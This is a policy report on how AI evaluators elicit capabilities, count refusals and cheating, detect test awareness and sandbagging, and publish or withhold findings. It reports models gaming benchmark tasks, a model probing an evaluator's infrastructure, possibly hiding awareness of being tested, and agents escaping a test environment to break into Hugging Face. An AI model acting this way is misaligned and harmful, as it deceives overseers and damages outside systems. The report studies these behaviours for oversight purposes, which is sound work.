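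The paper's running example is a set of hacking exercises on which a model did worse than expected. The researchers read some of the failed runs and found that the model had declined to carry out important steps. They searched for words such as "sorry" and found a few more cases, but missed others because models refuse in many ways. They then had an AI model sort whole runs into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. Evaluators can search for cheating in the same way. Dubois and colleagues recommend looking at successes that took suspiciously few steps and at models that solve hard tasks but fail easy ones.

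They also advise checking some runs that the scanner did not flag, to estimate how many cases it missed. Ideally, the people who label the runs should not know what the scanner decided or what result the researcher expects. An evaluator who reads only the flagged runs skips both of these precautions, which are ordinary in other sciences.

Dubois and colleagues set no common rule for counting a suspect run, and say that whether to exclude affected logs depends on the goals of the analysis. METR, AISI and CAISI have agreed on much of how to find cheating, but METR counts it as failure, while CAISI's rule varies with how common the cheating is.

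### Apollo's evidence on test awareness

Apollo Research reports how often a model verbalises evaluation awareness, meaning that it writes that it seems to be in an alignment test. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16% of Apollo's samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned that the lower rate was not clearly an improvement. Sol may have recognised tests less often, or just as often without verbalising it.

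The measured rate is the product of two unknown quantities:

spoken awareness = *a* × *s*,

where *a* is the share of samples in which the model recognises a test and *s* is the share of those in which it says so. Suppose both models recognised the test half the time. GPT-5.5 would then have mentioned it in 86% of those cases and Sol in 32%. If Sol had instead been as forthcoming as GPT-5.5, with *s* at 86%, it would have recognised only about 19% of the tests. Apollo's figures fit both accounts equally well.

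Other results in the system card make it hard to conclude that Sol thinks less about being tested. OpenAI had another model search Sol's reasoning for what OpenAI calls metagaming, meaning reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model's behaviour. On a set of OpenAI's own evaluations, Sol did this slightly more than GPT-5.5. Metagaming is a broader category than recognising an alignment test, and the tasks were different, so this result doesn't contradict Apollo's. METR also observed that Sol reasoned about the test environment and showed substantial awareness of its situation.

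AISI found that Sol voiced awareness of being tested in 3.2% of runs in one test of whether it would sabotage safety research, and in 9% in another. The rate depends on the scenario, and can also depend on how much of the model's reasoning the evaluator can read. AISI had Sol's full reasoning but not that of the earlier models, and cautioned against comparisons that rely on the reasoning.

Deliberate concealment is probably not the main reason for the drop in Apollo's figures, because Sol can rarely control its reasoning even when asked to. OpenAI tested whether models could shape their reasoning on request, for instance by avoiding certain words. When its reasoning was about 5,000 tokens long, Sol succeeded in 1.3% of cases, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5.

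A model can leave something out of its written reasoning without trying to hide it, though, if it doesn't need to write it down. AISI measured how difficult a mathematics problem models could solve with no written reasoning. GPT-5.5 solved problems that take a person 2.3 minutes, and Sol solved problems that take a person 3.6 minutes. Noticing that a scenario looks artificial probably takes much less reasoning than solving those problems.

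OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra can do far more without writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its limit at probably 15 to 40 minutes on a wider range of tasks, and cites an AISI estimate of 30 minutes for mathematics. For models like this, a chain of thought that never mentions a test is weaker evidence that the model didn't suspect one than it was for Sol.

Test awareness doesn't always lead a model to the right conclusion about a test's purpose. In one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, Sol was completely wrong about the purpose in roughly 70% of samples. In another, Apollo gave the model an incentive to answer questions incorrectly, and its accuracy did not drop. This result is evidence against one simple kind of sandbagging, but it is less informative about whether a model would underperform only on abilities it had a particular reason to hide. Training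 the model on the tested task is a better check for that.

Evaluators sometimes reveal by mistake that a model is being tested. Dubois and colleagues describe a benchmark whose error messages showed the model a file path containing the word "benchmark", which researchers discovered only later. Evaluators can remove such clues or build tests from real use. OpenAI takes past conversations and has the new model write the next response, and it found almost no spoken metagaming when it did this. OpenAI also asked a model to tell real runs of its coding agents from simulated ones. The model picked the simulated run 42% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But past conversations contain few of the rare, high-stakes situations that Apollo wants to study.

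OpenAI suggests treating a test in which the model voices such reasoning much like one whose questions appeared in its training data. Discarding individual runs on that basis would be too strict. If the models that mention the test are also the ones that behave better because of it, removing those runs leaves only the silent ones, some of which may also be affected. METR has a related concern about visible misbehaviour in general. It found Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection.

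### Credit, failure or invalid run

Some CVE-Bench tasks ask an agent to take a server offline by exploiting a particular vulnerability. Several models took servers offline without using the vulnerability, in one case by overwhelming the server with data. Whether such a run shows a capability depends on what the evaluator wants to conclude from it. AISI's transcript study suggests defining a problem in a transcript as anything that affects the capability claims the results can support.

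| Claim the score supports | How to count the run |
|---|---|
| The model can exploit known vulnerabilities | Failure, or repair the task and rerun it |
| The model cannot exploit known vulnerabilities | No evidence until a rerun |
| Someone could use the model to take such a server offline | Success, if the same method would work outside the test |
| One model is better at this than another | The same rule for both, preferably after a repair |
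| The model tends to break the rules of its task | An instance of the behaviour, even if the attempt fails |

For the first claim, counting the run as a failure is cautious, because the evaluator credits only what the agent demonstrably did. For the second, it would be reckless, because it treats a run in which the agent never had to use the skill as evidence that it lacks the skill. An evaluator who wants to rule out a dangerous ability and can't rerun the task should check whether the conclusion would still hold if the run were counted as a success. The conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol would not have held on time horizons alone, because 270 hours is far above the 20 hours that METR considered too low for catastrophic risk when it assessed Codex-Max.

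The third claim is about harm, and a real attacker wouldn't care which vulnerability brought the server down, as long as the method worked on real targets. A well-defended server might easily withstand a flood of data. Looking up answers online raises the same issue. A published solution to a hacking exercise is no help against a company's network, so using it shows little about real attacks, but published attack code for a known vulnerability could help a great deal against a company that hasn't updated its software. CAISI's ban on looking up such code suits a test of whether the model can develop an attack itself, but the score may understate what a criminal could do with the model and a search engine.

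When evaluators compare models, giving credit for exploits penalises models that followed the rules, but counting exploits as failures can penalise a model that would have succeeded without them. Evaluators can avoid both problems by repairing the task and rerunning it for every model, though they may no longer have access to older models.

One of AISI's hacking exercises was impossible to solve because of a configuration mistake. GPT-5.6 Sol ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure, and set off a security alert. The run is not a valid test of the intended hacking skill, since no model could have passed honestly. It is also weak evidence about Sol's ability to break into such systems, because the attempt failed against good security. But it is valid evidence of what Sol may do when it can't finish a task within the rules.

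## What evaluators record and publish

Other people can check how an evaluator counted a suspect run only if the evaluator recorded the decision. Evaluators keep internal records of their elicitation so that colleagues can repeat or continue the work, and they publish reports so that outsiders can judge whether a score supports the evaluator's conclusion. An evaluator can also sign a statement that the elicitation was adequate, and later results may show that the signatories were wrong.

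An evaluator can keep good internal records and still publish a poor report. It may keep every transcript of an experiment but describe the experiment publicly in two sentences, so outsiders can't tell whether any records exist.

### Records of the search

The record-keeping in AISI's 2025 protocol mainly serves AISI's own researchers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the first guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is also meant to help outsiders judge a test. AISI introduced it on 23 July 2026 in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on the same day.

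The Network wants evaluators to record:

- every setting they tried, including those they discarded, with the reason for each change, its effect on the results and the case for the final choice
- the sampling parameters, such as temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of tokens
- the reasoning effort, the number of attempts at each item and the method of combining those attempts into a score
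- the provider that ran the model, with any known details such as quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory
- whether safeguards were on, and any attempts to get around them
- full logs of the model's inputs, outputs and actions, and of any grading by an AI judge
- the versions of the model and the test code, with a label on each run that marks it as debugging, tuning or final testing.

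Readers learn the most about elicitation from the settings the evaluator discarded. In the earlier example, choosing the best of ten equally good prompts inflated the score by about 17 points, and readers can allow for this only if they know about the other nine. A record of discarded settings can also make a low score more convincing. If the model scored near 10% with 40 different setups, a poor prompt is a less likely explanation than if the evaluator had tried only one.

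The provider matters because two companies can serve the same weights with different results. One may quantise the weights (store them at lower precision) or allow a shorter context (the text the model can take in at once). The Network warns that such faults are hard to see in average scores, so a later reader who finds a discrepancy needs to know which provider ran the model.

Most of these demands concern keeping records, and an evaluator could meet many of them with a private archive. The Network does want evaluators to report the reasoning effort, the statistical uncertainty and any awareness of being tested that the model expressed. It asks them only to retain the logs. It wants discarded settings documented so that others can assess the test, but it doesn't specify who those others are or how they would get access.

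Record-keeping also takes staff time, and the Network does not say which items an evaluator with little money should prioritize. Full logs are a strong candidate, because evaluators can use them to answer questions that nobody had at the time of the test. In 2025, CAISI could search its old hacking and software evaluations for cheating because it still had the transcripts. Storing a log costs little, and an evaluator can put off reading it, which costs more, until there is a reason to.

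NIST's guidance gives these demands some official backing in the United States but does not make them binding. When NIST asked for comments on the draft, NIST AI 800-2, it wrote that consistent practices for transparency and reproducibility "are only beginning to emerge". The Network builds on the draft and refers readers to it for more detail on settings and software. The comment period ended on 31 March 2026, but the Network was still citing the initial draft in July.

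Neither document covers human uplift studies. NIST published draft guidance on those, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for consultation on 24 November, with comments due by 22 February. "SI" stands for superintelligence, the agency's new term. The American center was therefore still issuing draft guidance that month, although ABC News had reported that it no longer published its research.

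### Fixing the plan in advance

An evaluator who keeps records during a test can still change the rules after seeing the results. Preregistration makes such changes visible. Researchers write down their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before they collect any data, and place the document in a repository that dates it. Most jurisdictions require this for clinical trials, and many journals and funders in psychology and physics require or encourage it.

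Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, propose a version for AI evaluations. Their protocol has six phases:

1. The evaluators define the purpose of the project and its technical objectives.
2. They choose the tests and the method of analysis, and justify both.
3. They write a project plan and preregister it.
4. They run pilot tests and then collect the data.
5. They carry out the planned analysis and look into anything unexpected.
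6. They draw conclusions and complete the registration with a final report that explains every departure from the plan.

Evaluators may depart from the plan as often as they like, provided they explain why. They can also go back to an earlier phase, for instance if they find no existing benchmark suits their purpose. The registration may be public, private, or open only to a review board or another trusted party.

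Elicitation seems hard to preregister because evaluators can't know in advance which prompts they will think of. But they can fix the rules of the search beforehand, including which tasks are for tuning and which for testing, the final token budget, the number of attempts, when the search will stop, and how to count refusals and cheating.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows why the last of these matters, because the estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. METR already had a standard rule, so readers have less reason to suspect that it picked the figure it preferred. An evaluator with no prior rule could have defended any of the three estimates.

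CAISI took a step in this direction with its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, for which it says it fixed the benchmarks in advance. The choice of benchmarks made a large difference. On the ones DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On CAISI's, it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI cited no dated plan that readers could compare with the finished report, so they have to trust its statement. A public registration would have let them check it.

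Carro and colleagues consider their protocol a poor fit for evaluations on very short timelines, for purely exploratory work and for routine tests with settled methods. Evaluators may have only a week to test a model before its release, but they can still preregister by writing the plan before the model arrives. In the Network's description of preregistration, staff approve both the experiments and draft reports of the results before they begin to set up the model. Carro and colleagues also cite a 2024 statement by AISI that it uses preregistration to speed up its evaluations while maintaining quality.

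Preregistration records how much elicitation evaluators planned before they knew whether the result would be reassuring, but it doesn't make the plan adequate. If they register an unsuitable scaffold and a budget of a million tokens, they will underestimate the model's capabilities even if they follow the plan exactly.

### METR's declaration

METR's 2024 guidelines go a step further and ask the evaluators to state whether their work was good enough. At the end of an evaluation, METR wants them to declare that:

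1. They know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and don't think another team is likely to do significantly better on the test tasks.
2. Any safety margin they used is sufficient, so that their projection won't significantly underestimate what the model could do with more elicitation, scale or time.

The declaration accompanies a report in which the evaluators explain why each imperfect test run failed. They also list any warning signs and how they dealt with them. For example, a much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks suggests that they fitted the scaffold too closely to the development tasks.

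The first statement is about *S*, the score the evaluators measured, and how much another team could soon add to it. The second is about *S* + *m*, where *m* is the safety margin, and it holds if *S* + *m* is not far below the score that people eventually reach. An evaluator could be right about one and wrong about the other. For example, a team may have found every easy improvement available in March but chosen too small a margin for the scaffolds that programmers release in September.

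METR would ideally have both statements checked later. Another team would try to raise the score significantly, and the evaluators would compare their projection with what agents later achieved. Carlini's work on the Princeton benchmark was in effect the first kind of check. The Princeton team had made no such statement about Opus 4.5's score of 42% in CORE-Agent, but if it had, his 78% would have disproved it within weeks of the model's release.

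The first statement covers only what the evaluators know, so a team that hardly looked for improvements can honestly say it knows of none. The declaration is therefore weak evidence without a record of the search or a history of similar declarations that held up. Such a history would take a long time to build. If other teams challenged ten declarations and overturned none, the true rate of mistaken declarations could still be as high as 26%, because at that rate the chance of overturning none would be about 5% (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

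METR included no such declaration in its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not consider any of its time horizon estimates robust, so it could hardly have made one about them. Its judgement that the model would not enable fully automated AI research relied partly on other evidence, so that judgement could be correct even if the elicitation was poor. One report without a declaration doesn't show that METR has dropped the idea or never used it elsewhere.

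METR has published a projection that can be used for the second check. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it judged to be a low-risk incremental improvement, METR projected a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes for OpenAI's models by April 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested about two months after that date, had an estimated time horizon of 11.3 hours under METR's standard rule, below the projected worst case. Discarding the runs in which the model cheated raises the estimate to 71 hours, more than five times the projection. The check is therefore inconclusive, and more data on the same tasks might not settle it unless METR repaired the ones that allowed cheating.

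### Four reports compared

The comparison below covers four evaluations from 2026, three by single evaluators and one by AISI and CAISI together. It excludes Apollo Research because Apollo's findings on GPT-5.6 Sol, discussed in the previous section, appeared in OpenAI's system card. OpenAI decided what went into the card, so a detail missing from it would be weak evidence about Apollo's own reporting.

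CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro in a ReAct agent that comes with Inspect, AISI's software for running evaluations. A ReAct agent is a simple scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. "Not stated" means only that the evaluators left the item out of that report.

| | AISI on Claude Mythos Preview, April | CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro, May | METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June | UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3, July |
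|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Name only | Name and reasoning level | Final version and a safeguard-free one | Name and release date |
| Scaffold | Not stated | Inspect's ReAct agent | METR's ReAct agent | Not stated |
| Token budget | 2.5, 50 or 100 million | 500,000 or 1 million, weighted | Not stated | 100 million for the network attack |
| Attempts | 5 or 10 for Mythos Preview | Not stated | Not stated | 10 for the network attack |
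| Tuning and test split | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Fine-tuning | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Safeguards | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated which version produced the scores | Off for the American closed models |
| Testing time | Not stated | Month only | Not stated | Not stated |
| Treatment of failures | Explains one failed network attack | Not stated | Counts cheating in three ways | Not stated |
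| Uncertainty | Lowest and highest run, for the network attack | 95% intervals for overall ratings | 95% intervals for two of three estimates | 95% intervals for ExploitBench and overall ratings |

No evaluator mentions a tuning set or fine-tuning, and none gives the length of testing in days. These details would show how much work went into elicitation. The evaluators publish a fair amount about the final runs, such as how many tokens the model could use, but almost nothing about how they arrived at that setup or what else they tried.

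Of the evaluators, AISI reports most precisely how many times it ran each test. On the simulated network attack, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. Three older models had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million, so their averages are less reliable above 10 million tokens. AISI states this under the chart and marks where the number of runs drops.

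Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of its ten attempts. From these two numbers, a reader can calculate a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for the success rate. AISI's shaded band shows the lowest and highest number of steps in any run. Readers can easily mistake such a band for a confidence interval for the average, which narrows as evaluators add runs, whereas the band tends to widen.

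AISI also explained why Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, the range with industrial control systems. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of the range, so the failure was little evidence about how well it could attack industrial control systems. Without this short explanation, the score would have suggested that the model was bad at attacking them.

CAISI is the most precise about how it ran the model. It served V4 Pro from cloud hardware it chose and used the settings that DeepSeek recommended. To rule out configuration errors, it reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The Network recommended this check two months later. CAISI's agent came from public software, so outsiders can try the same scaffold.

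These details help a reader judge whether a low score comes from a weak model or a weak test. The GPQA-Diamond check makes it unlikely that the model was badly configured, but it doesn't test the agent, because the science questions don't need one. V4 Pro scored 44% on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5. An unsuitable scaffold or the budget of a million weighted tokens could explain some of that gap. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. CAISI lists no agent budget for that test, so the agent is much less likely to explain the gap, which makes it better evidence of a real difference between the models.

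One of CAISI's figures is harder to assess because the report does not give the sample size. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score of 32% on a set of 285 hacking exercises from a subset of them. A simple average would have a standard error of just under 3 percentage points over all 285 exercises, but about 6.6 over 50. CAISI's statistical method also accounts for each exercise's difficulty, so the true error may differ, but readers can't calculate it from the report.

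The two reports that AISI worked on show that disclosure varies within an organisation. In April, AISI did not state whether Mythos Preview's safeguards were on, but in July AISI and CAISI reported this for the American models. The abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from 1 December, warns that the tests ran with cyber safeguards disabled and that the results don't reflect performance in public use. This warning prevents a serious misreading without revealing anything sensitive.

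Some missing details may be in other documents. AISI describes its simulated corporate network in a separate paper, and CAISI defines its weighted tokens in the appendix to an earlier evaluation. METR has published the raw data and analysis code for the first version of its time horizons. Readers can reconstruct much of the general method from these sources, but they can't learn whether anyone adapted it to a particular model, because evaluators do that work anew in each evaluation.

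The International Network's guidance would not have required all of these details even if it had come out earlier, because all four reports rely heavily on agent tests, which it mostly doesn't cover. But recording discarded settings is at least as useful for agent tests as for multiple-choice tests.

### What to keep secret

Evaluators have good reasons to withhold some of what they record. The log of a successful hacking run may contain a working attack, and the log of a biology test may contain instructions that people could misuse. A description of a jailbreak is useful to criminals until the model's developer fixes the weakness.

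Publishing test questions also damages the test, because developers may train later models on them, deliberately or by accident. The Network suggests keeping questions or answers private for this reason. CAISI has kept PortBench private but plans to publish a detailed description of it, which would let outsiders judge whether the tasks are sensible without giving models the answers.

Evaluators who receive a model's raw reasoning or learn about an unreleased product usually have to agree to keep the information confidential. METR considers it useful for developers to be able to share technical details on those terms. Evaluators would probably see less without such agreements.

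Secrecy has drawbacks even when it is justified. Ghosh, ariG23498 and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* that private methods, code and data make an evaluation harder for others to examine or build on. If an evaluator releases only a score, readers have to trust that it ran the evaluation competently and reported the result honestly.

The importance of this for a low score can be put in numbers. Suppose a reader initially thinks a model is as likely to have a dangerous ability as to lack it. A model without the ability scores low 95% of the time. A model with it scores low 10% of the time after thorough elicitation, but 50% of the time after a quick attempt. Once the low score is in, the chance that the model has the ability is

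0.10 / (0.10 + 0.95) ≈ 10%

if the elicitation was thorough, and

0.50 / (0.50 + 0.95) ≈ 34%

if it was quick. If the evaluator doesn't disclose the effort, a reader can't tell which of these applies, and a government might reasonably accept a 10% risk but not a 34% one.

The usual reasons for secrecy don't apply to this information. An evaluator could write that three people spent six days on elicitation, tried 12 prompts and two scaffolds on 90 tuning tasks, did no fine-tuning, and took the final score from 30 other tasks. That would give attackers nothing useful and reveal no test questions. The dates of testing might reveal a company's launch plans if they were published before the launch.

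The case for publishing methods is less clear. If a particular kind of fine-tuning doubled a model's score on a biology test, details of the method could help someone misuse an open-weight model. The evaluator could then publish the size of the effect and leave out the training data, and readers would still learn that the untuned score understated the model's capability.

When material has to stay secret, an evaluator can give a reviewer access to it. METR's guidelines already provide for a third party who reads the transcripts and confirms that the evaluators followed the rules in handling each failure. Carro and colleagues allow evaluators to share a registered plan only with a secure third party. AISI and CAISI would be good reviewers for each other, since they have tested models together and can both handle sensitive material. The reviewer could publish a short verdict without the transcripts,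 and it would be more convincing if the reviewer had also spent a few days trying to get a higher score from the model.

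## Why access and practice differ

An evaluator may need permission from the company that made the model before it can publish its methods or let a reviewer read its logs. The evaluator's position depends on what its government or donors want it to do, what it can legally compel companies to do, and what it would lose if a company stopped cooperating.

### Mandates, money and dependence

AISI informs the British government about the most serious risks from AI and has close ties to the security agencies. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes a staff of about 100 in mid-2026, some of them from the intelligence agencies. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, came from GCHQ, Britain's intelligence, security and cyber agency, and Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, also advised the prime minister. AISI has no regulatory power. If a company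 stopped cooperating, the institute would keep its staff and its £360 million in government funding but lose early access to that company's models.

Companies have their own reasons to cooperate. AISI's red team got hacking tips from a new ChatGPT model in about six hours. The institute passes such findings to developers so they can fix their safeguards. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from the public in April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. AISI released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely.

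CAISI is part of NIST, a standards agency, so it writes guidance for others as well as testing models. NIST is not a regulator, and companies work with CAISI voluntarily. In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 shows that some arrangement with American companies was still working in July 2026, although AISI may have made that arrangement.

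The New York Times puts CAISI's funding for 2026 at about $10 million. AISI's £360 million (about $480 million) is not an annual figure, but even spread over ten years it would be nearly five times as much per year.

METR aims to find and publish evidence about what AI systems can do and the risks they carry. METR's *Updates* reports that donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, though they may pay this over several years. METR takes no money from AI companies and declines donations that employees of frontier companies make or direct, but it uses a significant number of free tokens from the companies. Donors could pay for tokens instead, but only a company can give METR access to its unreleased models and monitoring records, and METR would lose that access if the company withdrew.

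AISI is one of METR's donors and partners, so their agreement on a method is weaker evidence for it than agreement between two unconnected bodies would be. METR also earns a small part of its income by giving technical help to the European AI Office.

Apollo Research says it has been working with all the frontier developers on tests before release. It doesn't give fees or terms in that statement, so outsiders can't tell how much of its income depends on those developers. Apollo also has investors now, and its product for monitoring AI agents gives it a commercial reason to stay on good terms with companies that build or use agents. But if many other businesses buy the product, Apollo could become less dependent on any one developer.

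Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that independent evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining the institute, so he meets the first condition.

METR meets the financial conditions, but operational independence is harder to achieve. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), the team has six members, and Anthropic supplied their hardware and workspace. Closer access makes evaluators more dependent on the company, because more of their work stops if it shuts them out.

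### What the law requires

In the European Union, the AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to comply. According to Apollo's summary of the code, evaluations must be highly rigorous, both scientifically and technically, elicitation must minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers, for instance by sandbagging, and companies must add safety margins when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. Under the code, elicitation should also match what realistic misusers could manage, which is close to the standard AISI set itself in 2024.

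Under the code, companies must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, with two exceptions. A company doesn't need them if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It also doesn't need them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

This gives evaluators limited help because the duty falls on the developer, who chooses the evaluator, so neither METR nor AISI can use the code to demand a model. The code also requires testing to be "state of the art", but with no agreed token budget or amount of fine-tuning, a company has a lot of room to argue that its tests were good enough. Apollo wants official guidelines to specify that state-of-the-art access includes fine-tuning and intermediate activations.

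Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the Act. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, yet in early 2026 it let METR test its most capable internal model, which the code would not have required even if Meta had signed.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, also allows the European Commission from August 2026 to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and fine a company that refuses. None of the evaluators compared here has similar powers, though METR advises the office that would use them.

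American law requires less. California's SB 53 makes large developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a model's risks, but doesn't require them to use any. Apollo also points to New York's RAISE Act and to the 2026 defence authorisation act, which could support standard evaluations of AI that the government buys for high-stakes uses.

The federal proposals of late 2026 go further, but they had not become law by early December. Anthropic and the other companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would make risk assessments and outside testing mandatory and put evaluators inside the leading companies. Such a law would give evaluators a legal basis for access that a company could not simply withdraw.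 How much they learned would still depend on details such as how long the tests lasted and which versions of the model they received.

A request from a parliamentary committee may not be enough to obtain an evaluator's full report. On 27 November the House of Commons committee that covers business and science wrote to Anthropic about METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted report or the omitted information, because it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work. She accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Commons committees have a formal power to send for documents but few practical ways to enforce it.

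In the United States, Congress could issue a subpoena, as the journalist Kelsey Piper has called for it to do. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports her call. A subpoena would give Congress material that no evaluator can compel a company to disclose, and elected representatives have a strong claim to see evidence this important. But it could also discourage other companies from letting METR in, since the evidence would have attracted less attention if Anthropic had refused the assessment. A law that applied to every developer would avoid penalising the one that cooperated.

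Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that evaluators are ready for a formal auditing role. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies don't make structured claims about loss of control that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. An auditor would therefore end up vouching for somebody's opaque judgement. The objection is strong for loss of control but weaker for hacking, where a tester can check whether an attack worked, and a law could reasonably start there.

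### What evaluators may publish

METR has disclosed the terms of several of its agreements. They differ a good deal, even within 2026.

| METR's publication | Company's rights | METR's rights |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Redact or anonymise its own non-public information, or leave without notice; no right to approve the public report | Note redactions that it judged highly relevant to its conclusions |
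| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Review and approve the post | Publish freely whatever depends only on public information |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Review and edit the summary | Sign off on the final text |
| AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Disclose that there were redactions, and whether findings depended on them |

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and reports that it didn't change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. That warning is fair, because OpenAI may not keep to an informal understanding when the findings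 could delay a release.

Any company taking part in the Frontier Risk Report could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI appear in the report, but readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. A company that expected harsh findings would have had the most reason to withdraw, so the published findings could be milder than the full set would have been.

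METR also admits that its need for good relations with companies affected the work. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason, and set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but the omissions matter to readers who want to know which company is the most careful, because METR avoided giving that kind of information.

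The November 2026 assessment shows how much redaction can keep from readers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had earlier, but said it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

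METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. The largest piece of public evidence is a capability index on which Anthropic's progress since October 2025 has been about 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gives 1.4, so the public evidence alone doesn't settle how much progress has sped up. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the unpublished evidence is stronger, which may be right, but readers can't check it.

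Anthropic's reason for the redactions has some merit. Details of what speeds up AI research could help rivals speed up theirs, which would worsen the risk that METR was studying. But this is a much stronger reason to redact training methods and computing budgets than to redact how an evaluator tested a model, such as the number of prompts or days of work.

METR also limits what its staff say. Under its confidentiality policy, it asks them not to use non-public information when commenting on companies, and to avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company has a model close to doing some task. METR thinks even confirming that it lacks access to a model could be a slip, because people can learn something by elimination. These limits help METR keep the companies' trust.

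There is more public evidence about what AISI withholds than about who can make it withhold it. The New York Times reports that AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. The reason could equally be national security or a company's veto. CAISI and AISI did not name the American models in their Kimi K3 assessment, which may have been a condition of access or the institutes' own choice. OpenAI published Apollo's findings on GPT-5.6 Sol in its own system card, so OpenAI controlled that document. This evidence doesn't establish whether AISI, CAISI and Apollo work under terms like METR's.

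### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on what a company's staff feel able to tell them. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and their contact with outsiders became part of the dispute. On 2 October, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported that some of the material at issue may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI made its public statement a week later.

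In July, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, writes that the dismissed researchers had been involved in the investigation.

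OpenAI said it dismissed the three for a "breach of trust". It said an internal investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not specify what they had done.

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the researchers reject that account. Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told he had been fired for how he communicated with them. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni was working with other companies to make sure AI systems can still be monitored, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers warn that OpenAI's internal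 and external statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, and urge OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

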